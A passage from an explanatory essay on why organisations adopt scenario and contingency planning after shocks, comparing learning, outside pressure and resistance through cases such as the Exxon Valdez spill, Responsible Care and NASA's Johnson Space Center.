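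In the numerical example, a shock at a similar company should count for as much as a shock at one's own. A mine's own accidents, however, had roughly thirty times the effect of accidents elsewhere. Mines differ in their rock and equipment, so an accident at another mine is weaker evidence than one at one's own, but it is hard to believe that it is thirty times weaker. Madsen interprets a death as a wake-up call, which has more to do with attention than with estimating a probability.

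Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied how serious errors changed what drug companies did, rather than how many accidents they had. They developed a theory from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tested it on all the companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. There were 146 such companies, of which 48 had a serious error in that period, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*. A serious error meant that a company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, the regulator refused to approve one, or a label acquired a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind). After a serious error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more,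 and published more articles connected with new clinical trials. These changes weakened with time.

Haunschild and her colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention from innovation to safety, and the fall in patent applications suggests that innovation suffered as a result. However, some of the extra testing is hard to interpret because their definition of an error includes a regulator's rejection of a drug. A company that still wants to sell a rejected drug will often have to run more trials, whether or not its managers have changed their priorities.

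### From fewer accidents to planning

None of the three studies counted scenarios or contingency plans. The launch and mining studies measured accidents, which can fall for reasons unrelated to planning. Engineers may replace the valve that failed, or a mine may dig less coal while investigators are there. Madsen's explanation for the mines is that workers pay more attention to existing safety procedures. That would save lives, and it would count as learning in Cyert and March's sense if the mine made the extra care a rule, but the mine would still have no new plan.

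The drug companies' response is a little closer to scenario planning, because more testing is a form of preparation. But a clinical trial tests whether a particular drug is safe, which the company already knows to ask, while scenario planning is meant to raise questions that nobody in the company has thought of.

The studies offer stronger evidence that organisations behave differently after a disaster than that they take up planning because of what they learned. The second claim depends on individual cases, such as the New York Board of Trade's second trading floor and the doubters at Shell who were persuaded by the oil embargo. Both look like learning, but they don't show how often other companies went through something similar and wrote no plan.

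### Learning from a sample of one

Even if organisations do learn from a shock, and reason sensibly about it, they may learn the wrong thing because a single event can be unrepresentative. Suppose the true chance of the shock in the numerical example is 1%, as both companies first thought. Each year, about one in a hundred companies like the second will suffer the shock and adopt the plan. Each of them will then pay 1 million a year for an average saving of 0.3 million, and will lose 10.5 million on balance over the fifteen quiet years it takes to change its mind.

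Real managers are likely to do worse than this, because they are not such careful statisticians. According to Levitt and March, people often overestimate the probability of events that have happened, especially recent and vivid ones, pay too little attention to sample size, and assume that a big effect must have a big cause. After a disaster, arguments over blame and liability make it even harder to work out what happened. Levitt and March call it "superstitious learning" when people feel strongly that they have learned but have connected the wrong action with the outcome. If a company fails whatever it does, for instance because its whole market has collapsed, its managers may keep changing their routines in search of one that works. A burst of planning after a shock could be one of these changes.

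The main reply to this objection is that organisations can learn from more than the outcome of one event. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe two ways to do this. The first is to examine the event in more detail. After NASA lost Columbia in 2003, for example, the investigating commission went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Such an inquiry cannot establish how often shuttles will be lost, but it can uncover several weaknesses from a single accident. The second way is to simulate experience by studying events that nearly happened or could have happened.

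A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but by luck did not. Suppose the second company, before it has had any shock, finds fifteen near misses in ten years of records, and that one near miss in ten would normally end in the full loss. By a crude count, this is 1.5 shocks in ten years. The company's estimate rises to 1.7/30, or 5.7%, about the same as after a real shock, and it adopts the plan without having lost anything. Other firms' records can serve the same purpose. If the first company learned of six shocks in a hundred company-years at similar businesses, its estimate would rise to 7/200, or 3.5%, and even it would adopt the plan. This assumes that the shocks were independent. If six ports depended on one canal, they would all suffer from the same closure, and it would be wrong to count that closure as six shocks.

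Organisations learn from near misses selectively. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports on a study of airlines by Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley. According to Georgetown University, airlines learned from near misses only when they belonged to a category already known to have caused accidents. Other near misses could make risky behaviour normal, because nothing had yet gone wrong. The study's example is a Southwest Airlines flight that crashed through a metal fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000. An organisation that learns this way will gather far more evidence about dangers it already takes seriously than about the kind of shock it is ignoring.

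A near miss can even make people less careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and made riskier decisions. In effect, they counted it as a year in which nothing went wrong. Whether near misses add to an organisation's evidence about danger or distort it therefore depends on whether someone has decided beforehand what counts as one.

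Organisations can invent histories to learn from instead of waiting for events to happen. Insurers, for instance, can ask how a past event might have been worse. BRINK News' *The Worst-Case Scenario Is the Insurer's Best Tool* points out that people rarely do this unprompted. Levitt and March think that invented histories allow a richer and less political discussion than the real event does, because nobody is being blamed for something that never happened. This is also a reason to use scenarios, which are invented histories of the future.

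An invented history can change people's estimate of the damage a shock would do, but it can't show how often shocks will come, because the number of bad years people can imagine is unrelated to the number that will occur. Suppose the first company, which still puts the annual chance of a shock at 2% after its own, works through how the event might have gone and concludes that the next one would cost $200 million. A plan that cuts the loss by 30% would then save $60 million. At $1 million a year, the plan would be worth having if the annual chance of a shock were above 1.7%, so the company would adopt it. But if the estimate was too high and the loss would really be about $100 million, the company would be paying $1 million a year for a plan that saves it an average of about $0.6 million a year.

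## The view that organisations plan to satisfy others

The second explanation for planning after a shock is that other people demand it. When the canal's engineers wrote to the port about the worn lock gates, the port's director filed the letter and did nothing, and nobody else knew. Once the gates fail, the port's lenders and insurer, the shipping lines and the transport ministry will all ask what he means to do next time. He needs something to show them, whether or not he has changed his mind about the chance of another closure.

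This view explains why managers ignore even specific warnings, which is hard to explain on the learning view. A private warning creates no outside demand for a plan, so it is unsurprising that a director ignores one and then writes a plan as soon as the event is public.

### When a paper plan is enough

In the numerical example, the plan costs $1 million a year. After the shock has hit both companies, it saves the first, which held its belief firmly, about $0.6 million a year and the second about $1.7 million. Suppose an insurer takes $0.5 million a year off the premium of any company with a plan.

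The first company now gains about $100,000 a year by planning. It could instead pay a consultant $50,000 a year to maintain a document that nobody there will ever use. If the insurer can't tell this document from a real plan, the company gains $450,000 a year. The real plan is the better choice only if the insurer would recognise the unused document, and refuse the discount, more than about 70% of the time.

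The second company faces no such temptation, because a real plan is worth $1.2 million a year to it, including the discount. The same outside pressure therefore leads to a working plan in the company that the shock convinced and to symbolic adoption in the other, though an outsider who counts plans will count both.

### Three ways that outsiders shape planning

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic account of symbolic adoption in 1977. They argued that organisations take up practices that others consider proper because this brings legitimacy, and with it money and permission to operate. Some of these practices would interfere with daily work, so managers keep the two separate, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. At the port, a planning officer would write the plan, the annual report would describe it, and the harbour master would carry on as before. This can happen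 without anyone lying, as long as people assume their colleagues are acting in good faith and don't look too closely.

In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways in which organisations in the same line of work come to resemble one another. One is pressure from people on whom the organisation depends. After a shock, regulators can require plans, as bank regulators required stress tests after 2008. Investors can also ask for plans before regulators do. According to EY's *What changing climate scenarios mean for capital strategy*, demand for climate scenarios came first from investors, and rules in the European Union and California later added to it.

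Managers who don't know what would work may also copy an organisation that seems to be doing well, and a shock leaves more managers unsure what would work. This might explain why scenario planning was as common in Europe as in North America five years after the attacks of September 2001.

The last source of pressure to plan is the professions. Risk managers and company directors take similar courses, join the same associations and carry the same idea of good practice from job to job. The Australian Institute of Company Directors' *Climate scenarios*, for instance, advises choosing strategies that do reasonably well across several futures. After a shock, such bodies revise their advice, and a director who ignored it would find that decision hard to defend if another shock came.

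Imitation is the hardest of the three to classify. Copying Shell's workshops and documents counts as planning to satisfy others only if managers do it to make their company look well run. If they do it because they have evidence that scenarios helped Shell, they are learning from Shell's experience.

### Clarke's fantasy documents

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, took the argument further in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He argued that some plans, which he calls fantasy documents, promise things that probably nobody can do, such as evacuating Long Island after a nuclear meltdown. In his account, managers and experts use these plans to convince audiences that a dangerous system is safe and that someone is in charge of it. Reviewing the book, Guillén (2001) highlights the US Postal Service's plan for nuclear war, which set out who would replace whom in the chain of command and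 prompted members of Congress to ask who would be left to write letters.

Such plans usually treat an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of a familiar one. Electricity companies know how to deal with storms, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on their plans for storms. In Guillén's reading, this is how an organisation turns something it does not understand into a risk it can call acceptable.

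Clarke does not think all planning is like this, and he gives signs for recognising the planning that is. Most of them appear in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, from the University of Chicago Press. The signs are that the promises have no basis in experience, the planners have applied assumptions that hold for small events to large ones, they assume conditions will be favourable, and nobody has tested the plan realistically.

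### Oil spills in Alaska and the Gulf of Mexico

Clarke developed these ideas from the plan of the Alyeska Pipeline Service Company, which seven oil companies set up to run the trans-Alaska pipeline. State law required Alyeska to have a plan for spills in Prince William Sound, where tankers load the oil. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989) describes the plan as 248 pages long, with maps and lists of equipment taking up perhaps two-thirds of it. Alaska's regulators had insisted on a scenario for a large spill, which Alyeska's planners covered in about two pages that began by saying they thought such a spill highly unlikely.

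The table sets that scenario beside the one for a small spill. The percentages are shares of the spilled oil.

| | 4,000-barrel spill | 200,000-barrel spill |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 8 knots | 5 knots |
| Skimmed off the water | 25% | 50% |
| Recovered from the shore | 37.5% | 15% |
| Evaporated or dispersed | 35% | 30% |
| Left in the environment | 2.5% | 5% |

Alyeska's planners expected to recover 65% of the large spill, slightly more than the 62.5% they expected to recover from a spill one-fiftieth the size. They also assumed a lighter wind for the large spill. In both scenarios, they assumed that every message would get through and every agency would know its part. Clarke counts a recovery of 20% as a success, and wrote in 2010 that nobody had ever recovered that much on open water.

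On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in the sound and lost about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska had aimed to respond within five hours, but the first equipment took more than ten hours to arrive. The barge meant to carry the floating barriers was empty, awaiting replacement. Clarke reports that 4,000 gallons of dispersant were on hand, but an effective response would have needed nearly 500,000. The plan listed a salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay for early protection, but for several days no major organisation went there. Local fishers saved the bay by pooling their money and buying barriers from as far away as Japan.

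Skinner and Reilly (1989), in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, the official report to the President, concluded that the various plans had "an unreal quality" and had arguably made people more complacent. Alyeska had held exercises but had not made proper use of the critiques. One critique was that the company's coordinator needed to be at the scene of a spill, but when the spill came, he did not go there with the Coast Guard. Clarke adds that in the early 1980s Alyeska had given the members of its full-time spill team other main duties, which suggests that the company did not seriously believe in the plan.

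Alyeska's plan seems to have reassured the people responsible for it as well as the public, and Clarke resists the conclusion that the company was cynical. Alaska's regulators had approved the plan, and a Coast Guard vice-admiral's first reaction to the accident was that it was impossible, because "we have the perfect system". Clarke also doubts that any equipment of the time could have contained so large a spill, which Alyeska would have had to admit in an honest plan. He told Grist (2010) that after he gave a talk on the subject, a man came up to him and said quietly that he was probably right, "but we kind of have to pretend".

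Exxon's own plan complicates this view. No law required it and no government had to approve it. Skinner and Reilly found that it contained nothing specific to Prince William Sound and listed no equipment beyond a van and some sampling gear. Alyeska's plan was poor, but it was much fuller than Exxon's, and without the state's demand there might have been no large-spill scenario at all.

After the Exxon Valdez spill, outsiders asked for more planning. The President ordered a review of planning at major ports within six months, and Skinner and Reilly called for plans to cover realistic worst cases. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 then required the operators of tankers and offshore facilities to plan for a worst-case spill.

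In April 2010, a well that BP was drilling from the Deepwater Horizon rig blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. It released roughly five million barrels of oil, about nineteen times as much as the Exxon Valdez. BP had a response plan, and Clarke told Grist that the Department of the Interior had gone along with the company's claim to be ready. That June, Congressman Edward Markey told the heads of five oil companies that their plans for the Gulf were virtually identical. Several of the plans included the protection of walruses, which do not live there. This is a clear case of organisations growing alike, and the passages on walruses were evidently written without a Gulf spill in mind.

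Clarke suspected that BP's planners had assumed that methods from shallow water would work in deep water, though he admitted that he had no definitive details. The industry also could not call the event unimaginable, because another well in the Gulf had blown out in 1979. That well's blowout preventer (the valve assembly meant to seal a well) had also failed, and oil had flowed for nearly ten months.

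### Climate scenarios at Australian companies

Climate reporting is a useful test of this view because outsiders explicitly ask companies for scenarios. No single shock prompted this demand, so climate reporting offers little evidence about why organisations start planning after a shock, but it shows what companies produce when rules require scenarios.

Belinda Wade and colleagues, whose study Chermack and colleagues summarise, examined 24 large Australian companies in six sectors that are heavily exposed to climate change. They judged whether the companies' scenarios were plausible, coherent, transparent, internally consistent, creative and relevant. They added comparability because investors need to compare companies' reports. The reports did badly on comparability because companies had chosen different temperatures, data sets and assumptions, which left them free to pick a future that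 suited them.

Most of the reports were vague about method, and "only a subset" showed changed decisions, though Chermack and colleagues give no exact count. These were large companies in exposed sectors, where one would expect climate scenarios to matter most. Wade and her colleagues also point out that some companies leave much of the work to consultants, so the companies may lose whatever the consultants learn.

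Advisers to such companies have since reached similar conclusions. *Early climate disclosures lack quantification and strategy, analysis finds* (Partis, 2026) describes a review by the consultancy ERM of 33 reports filed under Australia's mandatory rules. Most declared serious risks, but few had strong strategies for dealing with them. *Lessons from year one of mandatory climate reporting*, by the accounting firm BDO, found that companies often set no triggers. They described a hotter future without saying when a site would stop being viable or what would make them change an investment. Both firms sell help with this work and gain if companies think their reports are inadequate, but Wade's academic study had similar findings.

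### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In October 1989 the industry's US trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes like this only in industries that the public regards as unsafe or untrustworthy.

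King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined what the programme achieved. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, including some for emergencies, but set no targets for results. Companies had to reduce their waste, for example, but could in principle comply by using less office paper. They assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a company for falling short. The association relied instead on embarrassing companies that lagged, in meetings where chief executives could see which ones they were.

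King and Lenox used government records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted by its size and line of business. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. Large, well-known firms were more likely to belong, as one would expect if they joined to protect their reputations. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members.

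Dirtier firms should have had the most to gain from advice on how to pollute less, so this result is disappointing for the programme. The programme may still have had an effect. If members passed good practice on to their suppliers and customers, non-members would have improved too, and comparing the two groups would not detect that improvement. King and Lenox also measured routine emissions rather than readiness for another Bhopal, because accidents are too rare to judge any one firm by, so some members may have prepared well for a disaster while polluting as much as before.

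### Can a plan adopted for show become real?

Supporters of planning can reasonably reply that even a company that adopts a plan for show has to assign someone to write it. That person gets a budget and a professional interest in the subject, and may start to ask why the rail contract has lapsed. Outsiders can also hold the company to what it has published.

A writer in Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, allows that Responsible Care may have begun as a way to head off regulation but argues that it went well beyond that. By 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 of its members' facilities now undergo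 third-party audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. The audits are a real change because they address the weakness that King and Lenox identified. The 6% cut is less persuasive without a figure for companies outside the programme. Clarke, a critic of corporate plans, told Grist in 2010 that the chemical industry generally did "a pretty good job" of contingency planning, though he gave no evidence.

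NASA's Johnson Space Center is a looser parallel. Its leaders rejected the 2006 scenarios, but the centre later created the post of chief technologist and staff began using the vocabulary of scenarios. That fits the idea that planning can gain defenders. However, the centre was not planning for show, since its director had sincerely asked for a twenty-year strategy.

BDO claims that in 2026 Australian companies began using climate scenarios in investment decisions and board oversight. If so, the change took about a year, but BDO has an interest in making this claim and doesn't say how many companies did this. The Gulf plans show that legal requirements can fail to have this effect even after two decades. Checks by an outsider seem to help. King and Lenox note that the nuclear power industry's own safety body twice passed its assessments to the government regulator, which in one case ordered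 a shutdown.

### Telling the two explanations apart

If managers have learned from a shock, their plan should change who can spend money and when. It should have a budget, someone with authority to act without waiting for the board, and triggers known outside the planning department. Alyeska fell short on the first two. It had weakened its response team, and one official told Clarke that nobody had been willing to make important decisions on their own initiative. Rolls-Royce did better, since its management turned down investment proposals that ignored the scenarios.

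These signs can show that a plan is real, but not why the company adopted it. A strict regulator can make a company buy a warehouse full of floating barriers even if the company has learned nothing. To separate the motives, one has to look at organisations with no outsiders to satisfy. If they plan after a shock as often as others do, outside pressure cannot be the main reason.

Shell is the best example of a company that planned without trying to satisfy outsiders. It built its early scenarios for its own managers, before any shock had led outsiders to ask for them. There is little evidence about companies in general. In Bain's survey for 2006, most of the smaller companies used scenario and contingency planning, and many of them must have had few outside investors to satisfy, so disclosure cannot be the only reason they planned. But small companies also have insurers, lenders and large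 customers who may ask for a plan, and Bain did not report separate results for private and listed companies.

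## The view that organisations resist the lessons of a shock

The third explanation concerns who does the planning. Suppose the port's director, who filed the letter about the lock gates, had also spent years arguing for the single large terminal. The letter was unwelcome because it cast doubt on that terminal. After the gates fail, he is still the director and decides who writes the plan, what it covers and which conclusions reach the board. He may want to be ready for another broken gate. But he has as much reason as before to avoid asking whether the port should rely on the canal at all, so he orders a contingency plan for lock gates and carries on with the terminal.

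On this view, whatever made an organisation ignore the warning also limits its planning after the shock. That would explain why an organisation can prepare thoroughly for the event it has just suffered but never discuss a larger danger that the same event exposed. The other two views do not easily explain this pattern.

### Why organisations ignore warnings

The British sociologist Barry Turner gave the classic account in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), drawing on official inquiries into accidents in Britain. In one accident, at Aberfan in Wales in 1966, a tip of coal waste slid onto a school and nearby houses and killed 144 people, most of them children. Turner argued that such disasters have an incubation period, often lasting years, in which signs build up that contradict people's beliefs about a danger, but nobody notices them or sees what they mean together.

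Several causes recurred in the inquiries. People who worked together shared beliefs that kept them from seeing certain dangers. They dismissed complaints from outsiders because they assumed outsiders knew less. Sometimes they dealt with a more obvious problem instead and felt that they had acted. Different people held pieces of the information, and nobody put them together. When the danger began to show, people played it down.

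In Turner's sequence, the disaster ends the incubation period by making the old beliefs impossible to hold, and people then revise their beliefs and rules, much as the learning view describes. The resistance view is right only if this revision is incomplete, as it seems to have been at NASA after the loss of Challenger in 1986. According to Porchlight's *The Power of Stories in Organizations*, NASA's reforms did not fully address the problems the accident had exposed. NASA's managers were not the only ones at fault, because the investigating commission had asked for better management communication in terms that Porchlight calls too vague to mean anything.

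In *Predictable Surprises* (2004), Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins help to explain why a revision might be incomplete. They examine events, such as the attacks of September 2001 and the collapse of Enron, that surprised people who already had the information they needed to foresee them. They distinguish cognitive, organisational and political errors, and a shock is likely to affect each differently.

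Errors of thought include overestimating how well things are going and caring too little about harm far in the future. A shock should reduce these errors, at least for a while, because it makes the danger vivid. Errors of organisation arise when departments keep what they know to themselves and nobody has the job of combining it. They will persist after a shock unless someone changes people's responsibilities. Political errors arise when people who benefit from current arrangements defend them, as US airlines did when they opposed costly security measures before 2001. A shock may weaken these people, but they often keep their positions and still want the same things. Resistance to the lessons of a shock should therefore be strongest where a warning failed for political reasons.

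Managers can hold mistaken beliefs despite a good deal of contrary evidence. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues review several examples in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*. When researchers asked managers in the Scottish knitwear industry to name their serious competitors, nearly all the firms they named were Scottish, although Scotland made less than 5% of the world's knitwear. British estate agents kept the same view of their competition through a sharp fall in the property market. Another study compared 25 years of letters to shareholders from two railway companies. One company survived because its managers adjusted its strategy as conditions changed. The other's managers made no fundamental change until it was nearly bankrupt, by which time it was too late.

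Managers' beliefs and internal politics can also reinforce each other. At a British clothing retailer that Gerry Johnson studied, managers played down information that conflicted with the strategy behind their success, and internal politics silenced colleagues who saw what the information meant.

Perini et al. (2024) use the term strategic inertia for top managers' failure to change a strategy that no longer suits its environment. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that sticking to a strategy in calmer conditions saves a company from expensive mistakes, although the term can make every refusal to change sound like a mistake. The railway study's lesson also depends on its choice of companies, one that survived and one that failed. A company that went bankrupt because it changed course too early would have suggested the opposite lesson.

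### Threat rigidity

Cyert and March expected managers to search for alternatives when results fell short. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, argued that a serious threat can have the opposite effect on individuals, groups and organisations.

When something threatens an organisation's vital interests, its people take in less information because they attend to fewer things and consult fewer sources. At the same time, control shifts to fewer people higher in the hierarchy. This small group, with its narrow view of the problem, then falls back on what the organisation has practised most.

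At the port, the director might begin meeting every morning with only his finance chief, cancel a customer survey to save money and insist on approving every purchase himself. This could work well for a familiar kind of trouble, such as a strike, because the usual response is probably right and he can order it quickly. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis* (2014) likewise says that habitual responses sometimes succeed but often do harm when the threat is large, new and unforeseen. If the shipping lines are leaving the canal route for good, the sales staff are likely to hear of it first, but they no longer see the director.

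Scenario planning needs information from outside the organisation's usual sources and people who disagree with their superiors and can say so, and threat rigidity removes both. A few senior people can write a contingency plan for a repeat of the last event using what they already know. If Staw and colleagues are right about threat rigidity, a threatened organisation should find it easier to write a contingency plan than to build scenarios.

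That prediction goes beyond what Barry Staw and his two co-authors proposed in 1981, since scenario planning was not their subject. They based their argument on earlier research, such as experiments on individuals under stress, and collected no new data. A later test, *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*, found that threats affected what organisations did as the literature had predicted, but opportunities did not.

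Researchers had concluded that companies facing a new technology cling to the old one just as it reaches its peak. *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?* argues instead that these companies' responses are rational, active and innovative, given what they could have known at the time. Improving an old product can be sensible while nobody knows whether the new one will succeed.

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of American newspapers suggests that a threat can make an organisation more willing to spend money but less willing to change how it works. Newspapers whose managers saw the internet as a threat put more money into it, but then ran their websites much like printed papers. An organisation could respond to a shock in the same way, by paying for a planning department that keeps to the old assumptions.

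Threat rigidity is better treated as a tendency than as a law. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of work and found that researchers had often strayed from the theory's core arguments and done little to develop it. It is still unclear which threats make organisations rigid, and under what conditions. Training may reduce rigidity. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (2009) recommends crew resource management, an aviation method that teaches crews to share information and junior members to speak up, but an organisation would have to adopt it before the shock.

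### The breakdown at Beta Co.

*Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team* (Hodgkinson and Wright, 2002) describes the best-documented failure of a scenario exercise. The two academics ran the exercise themselves at a company they call Beta Co, and report that it was largely unsuccessful. Before the workshops they interviewed the company's nine senior managers, and Wright and colleagues later published many of the answers.

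Beta Co. depended on one main product, which new technology was likely to replace. The managers knew this, and one said that if the company went on as it was, "in 10 years from now we won't be here". They were also afraid of entering new areas, because the company had little experience outside its main business and its latest venture had gone slowly. One manager called the team "talented amateurs" in those areas.

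Hodgkinson and Wright interpreted the interviews using a theory of decisions under stress by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. The theory follows a sequence of questions:

- Is it risky to carry on as before? If not, people carry on, with little stress.
- If it is, would changing also be risky? If not, they change, again with little stress.
- If both are risky, is there a realistic hope of something better? If not, they avoid the decision.
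- If there is hope, is there time to look for it? With enough time they search carefully, and without it they panic.

Beta Co.'s managers avoided the decision in each of the ways that Janis and Mann describe. They put it off. One said, "There is no real rush to adapt." They passed it to others. The manager who gave the company ten years also said, "The board faces a key decision, not us." And they exaggerated the merits of the existing strategy. One manager, hired to help the company diversify, thought diversifying might be unnecessary if Beta Co. came to dominate its current market.

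The workshops made it harder for the managers to keep avoiding the decision. They concluded that the new technology would certainly replace their product eventually, so they could not treat this as one possibility among several. They looked for other strategies but found none that worked in all their scenarios. The company could only carry on as before, though the managers now saw more clearly where that would lead. In Wright and colleagues' account, the exercise served only to "rub salt into a wound" that the managers had covered over, and they went back to avoiding the decision. Hodgkinson and Wright add that the chief executive's behaviour made the avoidance worse.

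Wright and colleagues compare this with a successful exercise at CBC Co., a whisky bottler in Glasgow. Before the workshops, 13% of the relevant remarks by CBC's managers showed them delaying, passing on responsibility or talking up the current strategy, compared with 33% at Beta Co. CBC was vulnerable too, since it depended on two brands and would have made a loss without either of them. But its managers mostly felt secure, and their main concern was bottling 25% more. During the workshops they realised that CBC was bearing risks for its suppliers and customers. Eighteen months later, a director reported that CBC had gone from being an independent bottler to managing the supply chain for its whole group.

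If this comparison is right, planning after a shock may come too late. Wright and colleagues argue that the best time for scenario planning is after managers have recognised a serious threat but before they have begun to avoid it, and nobody knows how long that interval lasts. A shock makes managers recognise the threat, but it may also start the avoidance if they can see no way out.

The comparison has only two companies, though, and Wright and colleagues say that it develops a theory rather than testing one. They also classified the remarks by their own judgement. CBC's new strategy gave its managers more control over production and orders, and managers would have less reason to resist a conclusion that enlarged their own role. CBC's success may therefore owe as much to the strategy its managers arrived at as to their state of mind beforehand.

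In 2006 the strategy researcher Richard Whittington reinterpreted the failure, giving more weight to how Hodgkinson and Wright had run the exercise. They replied in the same journal, *Organization Studies*, that he had misread their account. They had an obvious interest in blaming their clients' defences rather than their own facilitation, but they had also published a failure they could have kept quiet. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticises the literature for being full of apparent successes, which show nothing about the method's limits.

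Comparing Beta Co. with CBC cannot settle the dispute, because the two exercises differed in more than the managers' state of mind. For instance, CBC's managers had a workshop with an informed outsider whose job was to challenge them. But even if a better facilitator could have rescued the exercise at Beta Co., they would still have had to overcome resistance, so the dispute is more about whether skill can overcome resistance than about whether resistance exists.

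In *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions*, Matthew O'Keefe and Wright later described another failure. They conclude that a chief executive's aspirations prevailed even though others pressed him hard to rethink a fragile strategy. This looks more like politics than a whole team avoiding stress, since other people in the organisation were willing to face the problem.

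### NASA's Johnson Space Center

Leaders at the Johnson Space Center in Houston rejected scenarios before they could affect a decision. The centre had long built its strategy around destinations in space, which changed with each president's priorities. In 2005, two years after the loss of the shuttle Columbia, its new director asked for a twenty-year strategy that allowed for a changing environment. The account by González and Heracleous, as Chermack and colleagues summarise it, does not present this request as a response to the accident. The case is therefore better evidence about how leaders treat unwelcome scenarios than about what they do after a shock.

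NASA's planners chose a team from outside the centre's leadership, looking for people known for unconventional thinking. The team wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre concentrated on managing programmes; in another, it concentrated on excellence in operations; and in the third, it became an "integrator", linking NASA with private companies and other countries' space agencies.

The choice of team probably made the scenarios more original and easier to dismiss. Most of the leaders had spent their careers at a centre that dominated human spaceflight, and many preferred to assume that it always would. At their retreat in 2006 they set aside the outward-looking scenarios, which challenged the centre's position. They still planned for the future, but used scenarios of their own that were again about destinations and left that position unchallenged.

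González and Heracleous attribute this to mental biases, culture and power. The leaders' doubts had some basis, since no private company had put a person into orbit by 2006. "Unrealistic" was a fair forecast for the next few years, but the director had asked about twenty years, and a scenario does not have to be likely. SpaceX carried its first astronauts to the International Space Station within that period, in 2020.

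The idea of the integrator came up again in discussions during and after the retreat, and González and Heracleous connect it to the centre's later alliances and innovation programmes. It is hard to know how much the scenarios contributed. NASA began paying private companies to develop cargo spacecraft in 2006 and was preparing to retire the space shuttle, so the centre would have had to work with such companies anyway. *Logical Incrementalism as a Path to Strategic Agility* (Heracleous, Wawarta and colleagues, 2023) describes NASA as a whole moving through three strategies in small steps over six decades, so the centre could also have changed gradually without the scenarios. In 2021, according to NASA (2023), the agency's safety advisers were again asking for a twenty-year vision that included alternative scenarios.

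### Planning for acceptable futures

Many organisations take up planning after a shock, which is puzzling if they resist its lessons. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017), a review of 137 articles, reports Linneman and Klein's finding that scenario use among US firms rose substantially after several external shocks. APQC's *How Scenario Planning Helped NASA Adapt Fast to Covid-19* reports that 85% of organisations surveyed during the pandemic had sped up their use of scenario and contingency planning or planned to do so. That figure includes intentions, which Bain's surveys show to be a poor guide to action, but it still suggests that organisations were willing to plan.

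Supporters of the resistance view can reply that organisations plan for the futures their leaders find acceptable, as the leaders in Houston did. Balarezo and Nielsen offer some support for this, reporting that scenarios tend to be unimaginative, concentrate on current issues and leave out uncertainties. But scenarios could have these faults even if nobody is being defensive. People who look for information about the future tend to find what confirms their existing picture of it, so they may never think of the most threatening scenario.

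The reply also risks making the theory impossible to refute. If refusing to plan counts as resistance, and so does planning, no behaviour could count against it. A fair test is to find out which scenarios people proposed and which ones the leaders left out. Suppose the port's staff propose five after the gates fail, with these invented estimates:

| Proposed scenario | Chance within fifteen years | What the port would have to do | Directors' decision |
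|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping lines leave the canal route for good | 25% | Abandon the large terminal | Leave out |
| The lock gates fail again | 20% | Hire the rail shuttle | Keep |
| A storm damages the harbour | 10% | Strengthen the sea wall | Keep |
| A strike closes the port for a month | 10% | Set money aside | Keep |
| A rival canal opens | 1% | Find new customers | Leave out |

The directors could have left out the rival canal because it was unlikely, but they cannot give that reason for leaving out the shipping lines' departure, which their own staff thought the most likely of the five scenarios. That departure is also the only scenario that would end the directors' favoured project, so we would expect them to leave it out if they were resisting the lessons of the shock. If they had learned from the shock and were planning only to make better decisions, they would have kept it. If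 they were planning to satisfy lenders and insurers, the list should match what those groups had asked about, so a researcher would also need to see their requests.

The test has to cover whether the planners kept each scenario, how they wrote it and what they did with it. Alyeska's planners included a large oil spill because Alaska's regulators insisted, but they assumed lighter wind for it than for the small one. Beta Co.'s managers kept the scenario that threatened them most but found no strategy to meet it.

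Houston comes closest to passing the test, because there is a record of what the team proposed and what the leaders replaced it with. The record exists largely because González was there and later wrote about it. Most organisations publish only the scenarios they kept. Even full minutes would not record all the resistance, since employees who expect their director to reject a scenario may never propose it.

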